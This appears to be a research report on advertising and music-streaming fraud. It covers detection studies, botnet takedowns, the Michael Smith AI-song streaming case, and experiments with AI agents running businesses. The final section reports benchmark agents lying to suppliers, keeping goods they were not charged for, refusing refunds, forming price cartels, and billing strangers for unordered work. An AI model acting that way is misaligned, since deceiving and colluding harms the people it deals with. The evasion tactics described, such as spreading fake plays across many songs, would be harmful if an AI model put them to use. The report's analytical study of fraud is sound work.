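False alarms matter because genuine clicks usually far outnumber fake ones. Nagaraja and Shah ran three older detection methods on a week of Google data. When the fake clicks were spread thinly over many devices, the method with the fewest false alarms caught 53% of them and wrongly flagged 4.7% of the genuine clicks. If a network received a million genuine clicks and 10,000 fake ones spread that thinly, this method would catch about 5,300 fake clicks and reject 47,000 genuine ones. No network could keep rejecting that many of its honest publishers'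 clicks for long, so it would have to let most of the fraud through. Detection with bait clicks, using the same amount of data, would catch about 6,600 fake clicks and reject around 500 genuine ones.

However, the researchers tested malware whose developers didn't know about the trap. Bait clicks also work mainly against software that copies its victims' clicks, and much click fraud doesn't work that way.

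### Fraud hidden in popular apps

In *Dissecting Click Fraud Autonomy in the Wild*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) looked for Android apps that imitate human clicks so closely that, in their view, no one could reliably detect them from their traffic. They examined the apps' code instead of the clicks. Their tool, ClickScanner, learned what normal click-handling code looks like and flagged apps whose code differed from it.

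Researchers found 157 apps that committed this kind of fraud among 20,000 top-rated apps from Google's and Huawei's stores. Some of the 157 had billions of downloads. When the researchers scanned 100,000 random apps from Google's store, ClickScanner marked 584 as fraudulent, or about six in a thousand, compared with eight in a thousand among the top-rated apps.

The researchers then submitted the 157 apps to 65 antivirus engines, and 115 passed every one. This is a weak test of advertising filters because antivirus companies look mainly for software that harms the phone's owner, and a few hidden clicks may not count as harm. The researchers also didn't find out whether the advertising networks had paid for the clicks.

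ClickScanner's precision was 94.6%, so about one in eighteen of the apps it flagged was innocent. That figure doesn't show how many fraudulent apps the tool missed, because nobody checked the other 19,800 or so by hand. Many developers may not have known what their apps were doing. By August 2020, 83% of the fraudulent code was in ready-made advertising software that developers add to their apps, up from 14% two years earlier.

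### Bots that said they were bots

Advertisers pay verification companies to check that their ads reach people and appear on suitable sites. In March 2025 Adalytics, a company that investigates online advertising, published an audit of how well these checks worked. It collected records of web pages that known bots had visited over several years, and looked for ads that had been served to the bots.

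One of the bots belonged to HTTP Archive, a nonprofit that keeps records of how websites are built. It identifies itself as a bot on every visit, and its name has been on the industry's standard list since 2013, according to PPC Land's *Bot traffic costing advertisers billions as fraud detection fails, investigation reveals*. Between 2022 and 2024, bots that ran in Google's own data centres and declared themselves still received hundreds of thousands of ads for healthcare.gov, the American government's health insurance site. Some publishers, including Reuters and *The Wall Street Journal*, consistently showed declared bots no ads, so withholding ads from them was possible.

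Adalytics found cases where a tool from Integral Ad Science, one of the largest verification companies, had apparently labelled the same visit both human and bot. In other cases the tool recognised the bot, but the page showed it ads anyway. SEO Design Chicago's *Bot Traffic in Digital Advertising*, a marketing agency's summary of the Adalytics audit, says Integral Ad Science labelled declared bots as human 17% of the time and undeclared bots as human 77% of the time. Those rates apply only to the visits Adalytics happened to have.

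DoubleVerify, another large verification company, replied the same day. Its *Statement on Adalytics' GIVT Report* (2025) called the findings inaccurate and accused Adalytics of manipulating data to sell its own services. DoubleVerify's main defence, Campaign Asia reported, was that it removes declared bots from the count after the ad has run, so advertisers don't pay for them. It filters the better-disguised bots before the auction.

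Advertisers may well not have paid for many of the ads served to bots. Adalytics could prove that a bot had received an ad, but it usually couldn't see the invoice. AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* also says it is unclear whether advertisers paid. The audit therefore can't be used to estimate losses. Three buyers told AdExchanger that they pay the verification companies a share of the CPM for filtering before the auction, even if they later get a refund for the ad itself.

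The refund argument doesn't explain why a tool would label a declared bot as human. AdExchanger spoke to more than a dozen people in the industry for *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics*, and all agreed that these bots were among the easiest to spot.

### AI agents at the front door

DataDome, which sells protection against bots, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular websites in June 2026. Its *State of Bot & Agent Security Report, 2026* (2026) reports that 65.3% of the sites let all ten through, 2.4% stopped all ten, and 5.5% stopped every basic bot.

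The test covered only homepages (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*). A shop may reasonably let anyone see its homepage and check visitors only when they log in or pay. Many sites also allow some bots, such as search engine crawlers. Even when a site admits a bot, an advertiser may not be charged for the visit, because advertising companies run their own filters.

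DataDome says the share of sites with full protection fell from 8.4% in 2024 to 2.8% in 2025 and 2.4% in 2026. The latest drop could reflect a harder test, since the company added disguised AI agents and more advanced bots in 2026. DataDome's *Key findings 2025 Global Bot Security Report* (2025) also compared other companies' protection tools, which caught between 6% and 42% of DataDome's test bots. The comparison did not include DataDome's own product.

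On 29 October 2026, Resemble AI published a test specifically of AI agents. The company reported that six widely used detection tools caught between 3.1% and 14.8% of agents built to hide that they were automated. It said its own new product, which judges visitors by how they move the mouse, type and click, caught at least 98.8%.

Resemble AI named the six tools, but Rijo (2026), in *Bot tools caught 3.1% to 14.8% of disguised AI agents*, notes that the company gave no sample size, list of agents or false-alarm rate. Without a false-alarm rate, the 98.8% means very little, because a detector that called every visitor an agent would score 100%. The other tools' low scores are more informative, but they depend on which agents Resemble AI chose, and it had an incentive to choose ones its competitors would miss.

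Another seller, cside, similarly reports in *Best AI Agent Detection Tools for Web Applications* (2026) that traditional tools missed AI agents in 81 of 100 controlled tests. Older tools plausibly do badly because an agent can use an ordinary browser and read the page before it acts. But these tools had to classify one visitor at a time, while an advertising network can compare clicks from thousands of devices over three months, as Nagaraja and Shah did.

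## How long the operations lasted and what ended them

Tests like these measure whether a tool recognises a fake visitor. How long an operation lasts also depends on what people do after they recognise it, and the only evidence on that comes from past operations.

The table below compares fourteen operations, including two recent ones that HUMAN exposed. The first, exposed in 2021, was a botnet whose devices posed as televisions. HUMAN spent a year reverse-engineering its code, according to The Drum (2021). The other was Trapdoor, a group of Android apps with 24 million downloads (HUMAN Security, *HUMAN’s Satori Researchers Identify and Disrupt Multi-Layered Ad Fraud and Malvertising Scheme*, 2026). "First income" means the first income from ad fraud, and "by" marks the latest possible date.

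| Operation | First income | Noticed | Exposed | Stopped | Best evidence on takings | Found by | Ended by | Came back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clickbot.A | by June 2006 | unknown | by 2007 | unknown | at most $50,000 through Google's ads (calculation) | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| DNSChanger | 2007 | 2006 | Nov 2011 | Nov 2011 | $14 million received (court) | Trend Micro | arrests | not known to have |
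| TDL4 | by Jan 2011 | unknown | by 2011 | Oct 2013 | $20 million to $346 million lost, one internet provider (estimates) | unknown | probably sinkholes | unknown |
| ZeroAccess | 2011, probably May | unknown | by 2012 | Dec 2013 | $100,000 a day lost (estimate) | unknown | server seizure and civil suit | yes, 2014 and 2015 |
| Methbot | Sept 2014 | Sept 2015 | Dec 2016 | Dec 2016 | over $7 million lost (court) | White Ops | published address list | not known to have |
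| 3ve | Dec 2015 | about Jan 2017 | Nov 2018 | Oct 2018 | $29 million received, one branch (court) | Google and White Ops | arrest, then server seizure | not known to have |
| 2021 television botnet | unknown | about 2020 | 2021 | unknown | none | HUMAN | action by companies | unknown |
| VASTFLUX | unknown | by June 2022 | Jan 2023 | unknown | none | HUMAN | blocking | unknown |
| BADBOX | unknown | Jan 2023 | May 2023 | only in part | none | a buyer of an infected box | German sinkhole, in part | yes, as 2.0 |
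| BADBOX 2.0 | unknown | unknown | March 2025 | only in part | none | HUMAN | action by companies, civil suit | yes, as 3.0 |
| SlopAds | unknown | unknown | Sept 2025 | unknown | none | HUMAN | removal of apps | unknown |
| Trapdoor | unknown | unknown | May 2026 | unknown | none | HUMAN | action by companies | unknown |
| XCPE | unknown | unknown | Nov 2026 | unknown | none | Google and partners | loss of command servers | too early to say |
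| BADBOX 3.0 | unknown | unknown | Nov 2026 | unknown | none | HUMAN | blocking, loss of domains | too early to say |

The best start dates come from prosecutors, who had bank records and messages. None of the eight operations exposed since 2021 has a published start date, so any average duration covers only operations that ended between 2011 and 2018.

### Median durations

| Measure | Cases, with months from first income | Median |
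|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | DNSChanger 0, Methbot 12, 3ve about 13 | 12 months |
| Time to exposure | ZeroAccess at most 19, Methbot 27, 3ve 35, DNSChanger 47 to 58 | 31 months |
| Time to stop | Methbot 27, ZeroAccess 31, 3ve 34, TDL4 at least 34, DNSChanger 47 to 58 | 34 months |

DNSChanger counts as zero in the first row because Trend Micro was watching the gang before the period covered by the charges began. The median of 12 months depends on when 3ve is counted as noticed. Google and White Ops say that White Ops had seen low-volume bot traffic from one part of 3ve dating back to 2015, although they first took notice of it while assessing the damage from Methbot. If seeing that earlier traffic counted as noticing, both 3ve's time and the median would drop to about zero.

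The other two medians are the same whichever dates are used within the ranges shown, but they depend on what counts as stopping. For ZeroAccess, the table uses December 2013, when the clicking first stopped, although the botnet was later revived. Most of the stopping dates refer to traffic, and the money can arrive later, as it did for 3ve. If buyers don't withhold payment, an operator can keep collecting for months after the traffic stops.

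### Noticed early, stopped late

White Ops noticed Methbot 12 months after it started, and it ran for another 15 months. 3ve ran for about 21 months after Google and White Ops noticed it. Somebody who knew the traffic was fake was therefore watching each operation for more than half the time it ran.

The delays had different causes. White Ops watched Methbot while it was small, and the company already filtering its traffic couldn't persuade a large exchange to block it. *Russian cybergang scored millions in fake-ad scam* (Arbel, 2016) reports that White Ops knew which group was responsible and had told law enforcement by the time of the public report. The group's leader was arrested nearly two years later. The 3ve investigators chose to wait. Bjorke writes that Google identified the operation in 2017 and referred it to law enforcement.

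DNSChanger took the longest to shut down. According to Trend Micro's Japanese-language account, *巨大ボットネット閉鎖からおよそ4年、首謀者に最長6年の懲役刑か*, the company spotted the gang in 2006, but Estonian and American police began working together on the case only in 2009. The arrests came two years later. In the meantime, public pressure forced the gang to close its web-hosting business, which had many criminal customers. The public knew about these customers but not that the owners were committing fraud themselves. SecurityWeek reports that the gang responded to the closure by spreading its command servers around the world and moving many machines to a data centre in New York.

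### What the table leaves out

The table can include only operations that somebody found. Suppose nine frauds start on the same day. Investigators find four of them, after 6, 10, 14 and 20 months, and never find the other five. The median time to detection for the four published cases is 12 months, but the median fraud among all nine is never found.

Investigators are also more likely to find large operations than small ones. Suppose there are 100 frauds, of which 10 take $10 million each and 90 take $200,000 each. If investigators find 80% of the large frauds and 10% of the small ones, they find eight large and nine small. Nearly half the known frauds are then large, compared with a tenth of all frauds, and the average known fraud takes $4.8 million, about four times the true average of $1.2 million. The total is less distorted, because the 17 known frauds account for about 69% of all the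 money taken.

Some of the known operators were careless. Clickbot.A's operator left his server's source code where anyone could download it, and BADBOX 3.0's operators sent requests that failed a basic check of authorised sellers. More careful operators would be harder to find and would probably last longer, so the medians are probably too short for this reason also.

Two investigators who found the same operations independently could help to estimate how many remain unfound. Suppose one finds 20 frauds, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second investigator has found half of the first one's cases. If he finds half of all frauds, his 15 cases imply a total of 30. Together the two have found 25, so about five remain. With only three cases in common, the same calculation gives 100 frauds, of which 68 are still unfound. In general:

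estimated total = (first list × second list) ÷ cases on both lists

Different investigators sometimes find the same operation. TrafficWatchdog dates the first report of a BADBOX device to January 2023, Trend Micro's description to May and HUMAN's report to October. The Hacker News (2018) reports that other security companies were independently looking into 3ve before they joined Google's investigation.

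These examples can't supply the numbers for the formula because security companies publish selected cases rather than complete lists, and their discoveries are often connected. Google and White Ops found 3ve because they were studying Methbot, and anyone investigating BADBOX in May 2023 could have read the January report. It can also be unclear whether two names refer to the same operation. The Hacker News seems to say that Methbot was the botnet known as Boaxxe, but Google and White Ops connect Boaxxe to 3ve.

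Even complete and independent lists would give too low a total if both investigators mostly found the big cases. With the 100 frauds above, two such investigators would find 17 each, with about seven in common on average. The formula would then estimate a total of only 40.

### Blocking addresses and removing apps

Methbot stopped within two weeks of White Ops publishing its internet addresses, although a hosting company also cancelled the servers that month. Nobody has reported a revival. Blocking the forged addresses worked because they took a long time to replace.

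Blocking was much less effective against 3ve because its operators found new addresses and changed their code quickly after each surge in traffic. They had also prepared well in advance. The network at the centre of their address hijacking came online in 2013, years before the hijacking began, and Google and White Ops think its owners first gave it an innocent history.

Methbot's closure may not have reduced advertisers' losses for long. Ovsyannikov, who had advised its operators, was already running his own fraud, and 3ve surged in the year after Methbot closed. One of 3ve's three parts was about as large as all of Methbot. There is no evidence that Methbot's closure caused the surge, but people who worked on an operation can go on committing fraud after it shuts down for good.

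Nobody has published the operators' earnings, so we don't know how quickly their income falls after a store removes their apps. In its *Satori Threat Intelligence Alert* (2025), HUMAN Security said that SlopAds had 224 apps "and growing". Eight months later it reported another operation, Trapdoor, which also used ads to get people to install its apps and then loaded hidden ads on websites it controlled. HUMAN called this a self-sustaining cycle. Removing the SlopAds apps didn't make the method unusable, though the similarity doesn't show that the same people ran both operations.

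### Seizing servers, and suing for permission to do it

Taking over command servers or domains produced the fastest recorded drops in traffic. Several sellers of ZeroAccess clicks lost nearly all their traffic within an hour, and requests from 3ve's main botnet fell almost to zero within 18 hours.

TDL4's estimated losses also fell by about 99% after researchers began sinkholing its domains on 11 July 2012. Chen and colleagues estimated that losses averaged $616,000 a day before that date. Their total of $346 million leaves about $3 million for the following 15 months, or roughly $6,000 a day. They used the same rate to convert lookups into dollars before and after the sinkholing began, so doubts about that conversion hardly affect the percentage. But they could count only the domains they had identified, and they suggest that the operators may have switched to other ways of making money.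 Some of the decline may also have begun before July.

How quickly a botnet shuts down is a poor guide to whether it will stay down. *The ZeroAccess botnet is back in business* (Constantin, 2015) reports that ZeroAccess had already survived a disruption attempt by Symantec's researchers, who found a flaw in its peer-to-peer network. After the seizure of December 2013, its operators resumed the fraud within hours, then gave up the next day. Dell SecureWorks saw the botnet active again from 21 March to 2 July 2014, and once more from 15 January 2015.

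The botnet was much smaller when it returned. Dell SecureWorks counted 55,208 internet addresses over nine days that January, about a twentieth of the 1.1 million that a partner of Pearce and colleagues had counted over six days in December 2013. The operators hadn't tried to infect any new computers and were using what was left of the old network. The seizure therefore did lasting damage even though it didn't end the fraud.

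BADBOX, by contrast, survived Germany's sinkhole of December 2024, which CyberInsider describes as a partial dismantling. Three months later, HUMAN disclosed BADBOX 2.0, with more than a million infected devices, up from 74,000. The operators could still get new devices infected before sale.

A civil suit can provide the legal authority for a seizure, as Microsoft's did against ZeroAccess. Cutting off the servers caused the quick fall in clicks, so the case doesn't show that a suit alone would have worked. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) announced a suit against operators the company couldn't name. HUMAN disclosed BADBOX 3.0 sixteen months later. No published figures show whether the suit reduced the operators' income in between.

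### Stopping the payment

Buyers can withhold some of a fraudster's earnings if they learn of the fraud before the bill is due. ExchangeWire (2017) pointed out that White Ops published its findings less than 60 days after Methbot's traffic peaked, and that publishers are usually paid later than that. Buyers who downloaded the list of addresses could have refused to pay for the busiest weeks.

Withholding recent payments matters most when a fraud grows quickly. Suppose an operator earns $10,000 a month for 25 months and then $200,000 in each of the next two. If buyers withhold the last two months' payments, he loses $400,000 of his $650,000, even though he went unpunished for more than two years. If his earnings had been steady, he would lose only two of his 27 months' income.

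The amount buyers withheld from Methbot is unknown. To withhold payment, each buyer has to check its own records, and the fraudster may have other accounts. Google closed thousands of publisher accounts connected with BADBOX 2.0, so the operators had been able to open thousands.

### Arrest

Arrests ended DNSChanger, and an arrest began the final action against 3ve. Neither is known to have come back, although one member of each group was still at large years later. Arrest looks like the most lasting remedy, but the evidence is weak because investigators also took over the servers and seized money in both cases, so it's impossible to tell how much the arrests contributed. Methbot stayed down for two years before anyone was arrested.

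Google and White Ops give a reason to think arrests matter. In their experience, companies usually trace a fraud and cut it off, but take no further action. The operators lose money but can start another fraud, and the risk of such losses hasn't deterred them. However, arresting one group doesn't stop others from using the same malware. TDL4 kept running for almost two years after the arrest of the DNSChanger gang, which had helped to distribute it.

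### Patterns that may apply to other frauds

In the three cases where we know both when the fraud was noticed and when it ended (DNSChanger, Methbot and 3ve), it continued for between 15 months and about five years after being noticed. Better detection would make frauds end sooner only if the person who detects them can stop the payment or persuade somebody else to. Three cases are too few to predict the length of the delay, especially since investigators deliberately prolonged one of them.

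Rapid growth preceded serious action against both Methbot and 3ve. White Ops published its findings two months after Methbot's volume jumped, and Google and White Ops began their joint investigation when 3ve surged. With only two cases, this may be a coincidence. If it is a real pattern, an operator could avoid attention by running many small frauds with no obvious connection between them. The table would contain few such operators even if they were common.

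A fraud seems to come back only when its operators keep the part that is hardest to replace. Methbot's operators lost their addresses and did not return. ZeroAccess's operators kept a working network and BADBOX's kept their supply of infected boxes, and both frauds came back. This pattern rests on only three operations. In a fraud run by AI agents, software would probably be easy to replace, but payment accounts with a long, clean history might not be, because agents can't build that history quickly.

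The evidence that buyers can withhold payment comes from two cases, Methbot and 3ve, in which the money took months to arrive. A fraud that pays out within a day would give buyers almost no time to act. Arrests have also become a less reliable guide to how operations end, because none of the eight operations exposed since 2021 is known to have ended in one.

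## Recorded cases of AI-made content sold to fake audiences

Arrests for ad fraud have become rare, but American prosecutors recently convicted Michael Smith, a musician from North Carolina, of a similar fraud involving music streaming. Smith owned hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and had bots play them on Amazon Music, Apple Music, Spotify and YouTube Music. He supplied the songs, faked the listeners and collected the royalties, which makes his case the closest precedent for AI agents that carry out a fraud from start to finish.

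Most of the detail comes from the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024). Smith later pleaded guilty to one of its three charges, so the court did not test all of its allegations.

### How a fake listener earns royalties

A streaming platform generally sets aside a percentage of its revenue for royalties and divides it by each song's share of the plays. Suppose the pool for one month is $1 million and real people play 200 million songs, so each play earns half a cent. If a fraudster adds 2 million fake plays, he collects about $9,900. A musician with 100,000 real plays then gets $495 instead of $500 and has no way of knowing that $5 is missing.

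The platform pays out the same total whether the listeners are real or fake, and it gains a little if the fake ones have paid subscriptions, as Smith's did. Because the money lost is mostly other people's, the platform has less reason to look for fakes than an advertiser, who loses his own money when he buys fake views. At sentencing, Smith's lawyers argued that he had not really affected any artist or songwriter, according to *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026). Prosecutors disputed this. Each musician may well have lost very little, but together they lost what Smith gained.

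In October 2017 Smith emailed himself a calculation of what his bots could earn. He had 52 accounts with cloud computing services, and each ran 20 listener accounts, or 1,040 in all. Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, and he assumed half a cent per play:

1,040 accounts × 636 songs × $0.005 = $3,307 a day

That is about $95 a month for each account. Smith usually bought family plans, the cheapest way to get several accounts at once. If a six-person plan cost $15 a month, each fake listener cost him $2.50 a month.

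In April 2023 bots played Smith's songs 80.9 million times on YouTube Music alone, or 2.7 million times a day, according to Tom's Hardware's *American jailed for commanding 10,000 bots to stream his own AI-generated songs*. The month's total was nearly nine times that of Taylor Swift's whole catalogue. Music Business Worldwide's *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m* gives the fraud's peak as 661,440 plays a day, but that figure is based on an email Smith wrote a year before he had any AI songs, and at times he later had as many as 10,000 active accounts.

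### Why he needed so many songs

Smith knew that platforms looked for songs with suspiciously many plays. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote to a partner in May 2019. His income depended only on the total number of plays, so he could spread them over as many songs as he owned. The table shows the 661,440 daily plays from his email spread this way.

| Songs in the catalogue | Plays per song per day | Royalties per day |
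|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6,614 | $3,307 |
| 10,000 | 66 | $3,307 |
| 200,000 | about 3 | $3,307 |

Three plays a day is not unusual for a song by an unknown musician, so a filter strict enough to catch it would also catch many real musicians. The indictment overstates this when it says that a billion plays spread over tens of thousands of songs would leave each with only a couple. Each would have tens of thousands, though over several years that might be only a few dozen a day.

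Clickbot.A's operator had used the same idea when he spread his clicks over many internet addresses, with a limit of twenty clicks each. Smith instead spread his plays over many songs. His fake listeners did not behave much like people, since an account that plays 636 songs a day plays one every two and a quarter minutes, day and night.

Making the fake listeners more realistic would have cost Smith most of his profit. An account that played 30 songs a day would have earned $4.50 a month, not much more than the assumed $2.50 for its subscription. He would also have needed about 22,000 accounts to reach the same number of plays. He bought email addresses in bulk, but had to pay workers abroad and accomplices in the United States to open the streaming accounts by hand. An AI agent that could fill in the forms would remove some of that labour, but somebody would still have to pay for the subscriptions.

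Spreading the plays across thousands of invented artists also did not hide the total. The royalties went to Smith, so an organisation that added up plays by payee could see that a little-known musician appeared to have an enormous audience.

### Where the songs came from

Smith's own catalogue was far too small, so he first used songs belonging to a music publicist, and then tried to sell fake plays to other musicians for a fee or a share of their royalties. Neither brought in enough music. In 2018 he began working with a music promoter and the chief executive of an AI music company, and that October his bots started playing AI-generated songs.

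Under a contract signed in February 2019, the company agreed to supply between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month. Smith would own the songs and pay the company $2,000 a month or 15% of what they earned, whichever was more. The files arrived with strings of letters and numbers for names, and Smith gave them randomly generated titles and artists, such as the song "Zygotic Washstands" and the artist "Calorie Event".

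Because the listeners were machines, the quality of the music mattered only if somebody at a platform or distributor checked. In March 2019 the chief executive told Smith that the songs were not music but "instant music". In August 2020 he wrote that the songs were now 10 to 20 times better and that his software could also generate vocals. Prosecutors thought such improvements made the fraud harder to detect.

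At first, the AI songs seem to have kept the fraud going more than they increased its income. In June 2019 Smith reported earning about $110,000 a month, only slightly more than the $99,000 he had estimated in 2017 that his bots could earn, though comparing reported income with an estimate is rough. But by 2019 the platforms had tightened their fraud policies. Smith asked for another 10,000 songs so he could spread the plays across more songs.

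### Six years of warnings

Companies challenged Smith at least four times. In March 2018 a distributor, a company that delivers music to the platforms, told him that one of his songs showed signs of fake plays. He replied that he had no intention of committing fraud and asked the company to release the song anyway. That October, after reports from several platforms, the distributor said it would remove all his music. Smith called the accusation "absolutely wrong and crazy" and asked how to appeal.

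In March 2019, a streaming platform told one of Smith's distributors that he had committed streaming fraud. Smith wrote to the platform, accused it of slandering him and withholding his money, and demanded proof.

The Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), a nonprofit that passes one type of royalty from American platforms to songwriters, stopped paying Smith in the spring of 2023. It asked how he could produce so much music so quickly. His representatives demanded proof and insisted that a human had written all of it. In March of that year, Smith promised a distributor in Florida that he would not engage in fraudulent streaming.

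Music Business Worldwide quotes the MLC as saying it identified the fraud early. That may be true by its own records, but a distributor had warned Smith five years earlier. If one company refused to deal with him, he could look for another. The MLC controlled only part of the money, because other organisations pay songwriters when their music is performed, and the platforms pay performers through distributors and record companies.

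Smith's accusers had told him exactly what they suspected, but in February 2024, almost six years after the first warning, he was still boasting about his earnings in an email. None of the botnet frauds with known dates lasted that long after someone noticed them.

### Five figures for the takings

| Sum | What it is |
|---|---|
| $1.2 million a year | Smith's 2017 estimate of what 1,040 accounts could earn |
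| $110,000 a month | His report to his partners in June 2019 |
| $12 million | His boast in 2024 about royalties since 2019, from over 4 billion plays |
| More than $10 million | The indictment's figure for 2017 to 2024 |
| $8,091,843.64 | The amount he agreed to forfeit when he pleaded guilty |

The last figure comes from Help Net Security's *Fake AI songs streamed billions of times, netting fraudster $10 million*. It is the most reliable of the five because both sides accepted it, but it was part of a plea deal and could be low. Smith's $12 million may include money that platforms withheld, or he may have exaggerated. The $12 million works out at 0.3 cents per play, which is plausible because plays often earn less than a cent, according to the indictment.

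Smith took in $8.1 million over about seven years, or a little over $3,000 a day. The judge thought Methbot had cost advertisers about the same amount in about a third of the time.

Smith spent much of the money on running the fraud. Between about 2020 and 2023 he moved $1.3 million of the royalties onto debit cards to pay for the fake listeners' subscriptions. The cards were in the names of invented employees so that the accounts seemed to have different owners. In 2019 the promoter and the chief executive were each receiving 10% of the proceeds. CMU's *American man pleads guilty to multi million dollar streaming fraud* attributes the many tracks, accounts, cards and helpers to his efforts to hide the fraud. An operator with his own song generator would not have to share the proceeds with a supplier, but would still need the cards and accounts.

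### Eighteen months in prison

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with wire fraud and two conspiracy offences, each carrying up to 20 years in prison. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which carries a maximum of five years. On 6 October Judge John Koeltl sentenced him to 18 months, although prosecutors had asked for nearly four years. Nobody has disclosed whether the promoter or the chief executive will face charges.

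Cooke describes this as the first conviction for streaming fraud in the United States. A trade group, the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, had told the court that people commit such fraud partly because they see little legal risk. Denmark had already jailed a man in March 2024 for using bots to inflate the plays of 689 tracks. His sentence was also 18 months, but an appeal court raised it to 24 after finding more extensive fraud.

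In its press release *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison* (2026), the US Department of Justice calls Smith's scheme a "super-intelligence assisted" fraud, which greatly exaggerates the part AI played. A song generator from 2018 made the music, and the bots ran macros, short pieces of code that kept the songs playing. Nothing in the indictment suggests that an AI system planned or managed any part of the scheme.

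### The view from a streaming platform

A platform's counts of uploads and plays can indicate how common this kind of fraud is, which one prosecution can't. Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. Townhall repeats an earlier Deezer figure of 60,000. Fully AI-generated tracks accounted for only 1% to 3% of plays, and in 2025 up to 85% of their plays were fraudulent.

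If 85% of AI-song plays on Deezer were still fake in 2026, they would make up 0.9% to 2.6% of all plays on the service. At that rate, a service that paid out $1 billion a year in royalties and removed none of the fake plays would send $9 million to $26 million to fraudsters. That is a lot of money for the fraudsters, but a small enough share of royalties that honest musicians would struggle to notice the loss.

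The 85% is a maximum and covers only the plays that Deezer recognised as fraudulent, a classification outsiders can't check. It also leaves out fake plays of music made by people, which could be a larger problem, since at least 97% of plays are of music that Deezer doesn't class as fully AI-generated.

Smith's method would produce a huge number of tracks with very few plays each, but so would many people uploading AI songs in good faith and finding no listeners. The high rate of fraud suggests that bots account for most of the plays these songs do get. It does not suggest that most uploaders are fraudsters, because a few operators with large catalogues could be responsible for most of the fake plays.

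Apple Music has doubled its penalties for streaming fraud, citing AI's effect on fraud as one reason, according to Townhall.

### The work left to people

Smith's fraud involved several different jobs, and AI did one of them.

| Job | Who or what did it |
|---|---|
| Making the songs | The AI company's software |
| Opening listener accounts | Paid workers and accomplices |
| Playing the songs | Macros that Smith had bought and modified |
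| Paying for subscriptions | Smith, with cards in false names |
| Answering accusations | Smith and his representatives |
| Collecting the royalties | Smith, through distributors and rights organisations |

AI also wrote the articles for AutoBait, a group of more than 200 websites that came to light in March 2026. The instructions to the model had been left exposed, which is unusually direct evidence of how the articles were produced. Such instructions can't show whether a site's visitors are people who chose to visit, people tricked into coming, or bots.

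Software can now also do much of the daily work of running an operation. In July 2026 Trend Micro described a man who operated a botnet through an AI tool and did only about 11% of the work himself. Smith had needed partners, hired workers and years of his own time. But the man's share of the work is a poor measure of his control, because a person can leave nearly all the tasks to an AI tool and still make every important decision.

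In these cases, AI now makes the product and does much of the work of running the machines. None of the frauds is known to have run without a human operator, and no AI system is known to have opened a payment account and collected the money for itself. Court records are unlikely to reveal such a case, because prosecutors can charge only people and companies. If an agent committed fraud unprompted through its owner's account, investigators following the money would find the owner first.

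## Experiments on whether AI agents can and will commit fraud

Researchers have given AI agents money, accounts and a goal, and recorded what they did. Some of these experiments test whether an agent can keep a money-making operation going, and others test whether it cheats when nobody has told it to. An agent that cheats doesn't always make money. In one test with real money, agents billed strangers more than $12,000 for work nobody had ordered but earned nothing.

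### A year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, has AI agents run a simulated vending machine. The agents find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices and restock. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) described the first version in February 2025, when every model had runs that failed. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into "meltdown" loops from which they rarely recovered.

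The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, gives each agent $500 and a simulated year, and scores it on its final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. In the "Arena" version, several agents compete at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (24 September 2026) reports the balances and how the models behaved.

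| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it was never charged for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds, rejected price-fixing about 30 times |

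An earlier Grok model, Grok 4.3, had finished with $35. Agents can now keep a small business going through thousands of messages at modest cost. A simulated year with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees to the model's provider. Astra made slightly more money without lying, but a simulated year with it costs $810.

The simulation leaves out much of what a fraudster has to do. Sales depend on things like price, weather and the day of the week, so the agent never has to persuade anyone to visit. The agent also starts with a working bank account.

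### Real money and almost no customers

Agents have done much worse with real businesses. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (September 2026), seven models each got a computer, $300 in a bank account, an email address, an account with the payment company Stripe, and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. Together they sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their sites, none of whom bought anything. They spent about $360 of their capital, and running the models cost $2,800. Most of the agents chose to sleep for much of the time, one for over 40 hours straight.

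Andon Labs began a similar test on 30 November 2026, with newer models and more money. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited sales messages and required easy refunds. All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models.

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
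|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

Astra lost the least money because it was the least active. Fable sold things like same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but only 1.7% of the people who clicked its ads bought anything, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. The funeral programmes made two sales and lost $503, the most of any business, according to Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

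Three days is a short time for any new business to start making money. The failures are also weaker evidence about ad fraud than they seem, because these agents lacked customers, and an operator of end-to-end fraud fabricates his own. Bottleneck Labs' revenue figure of zero excludes $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself, which may only have been a test of the checkout but was technically a simulated sale.

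### Who opened the accounts

In both tests with real money, the experimenters gave the agents bank and Stripe accounts. The tests therefore don't show whether an agent could open such accounts alone, which may be the hardest step in an autonomous fraud.

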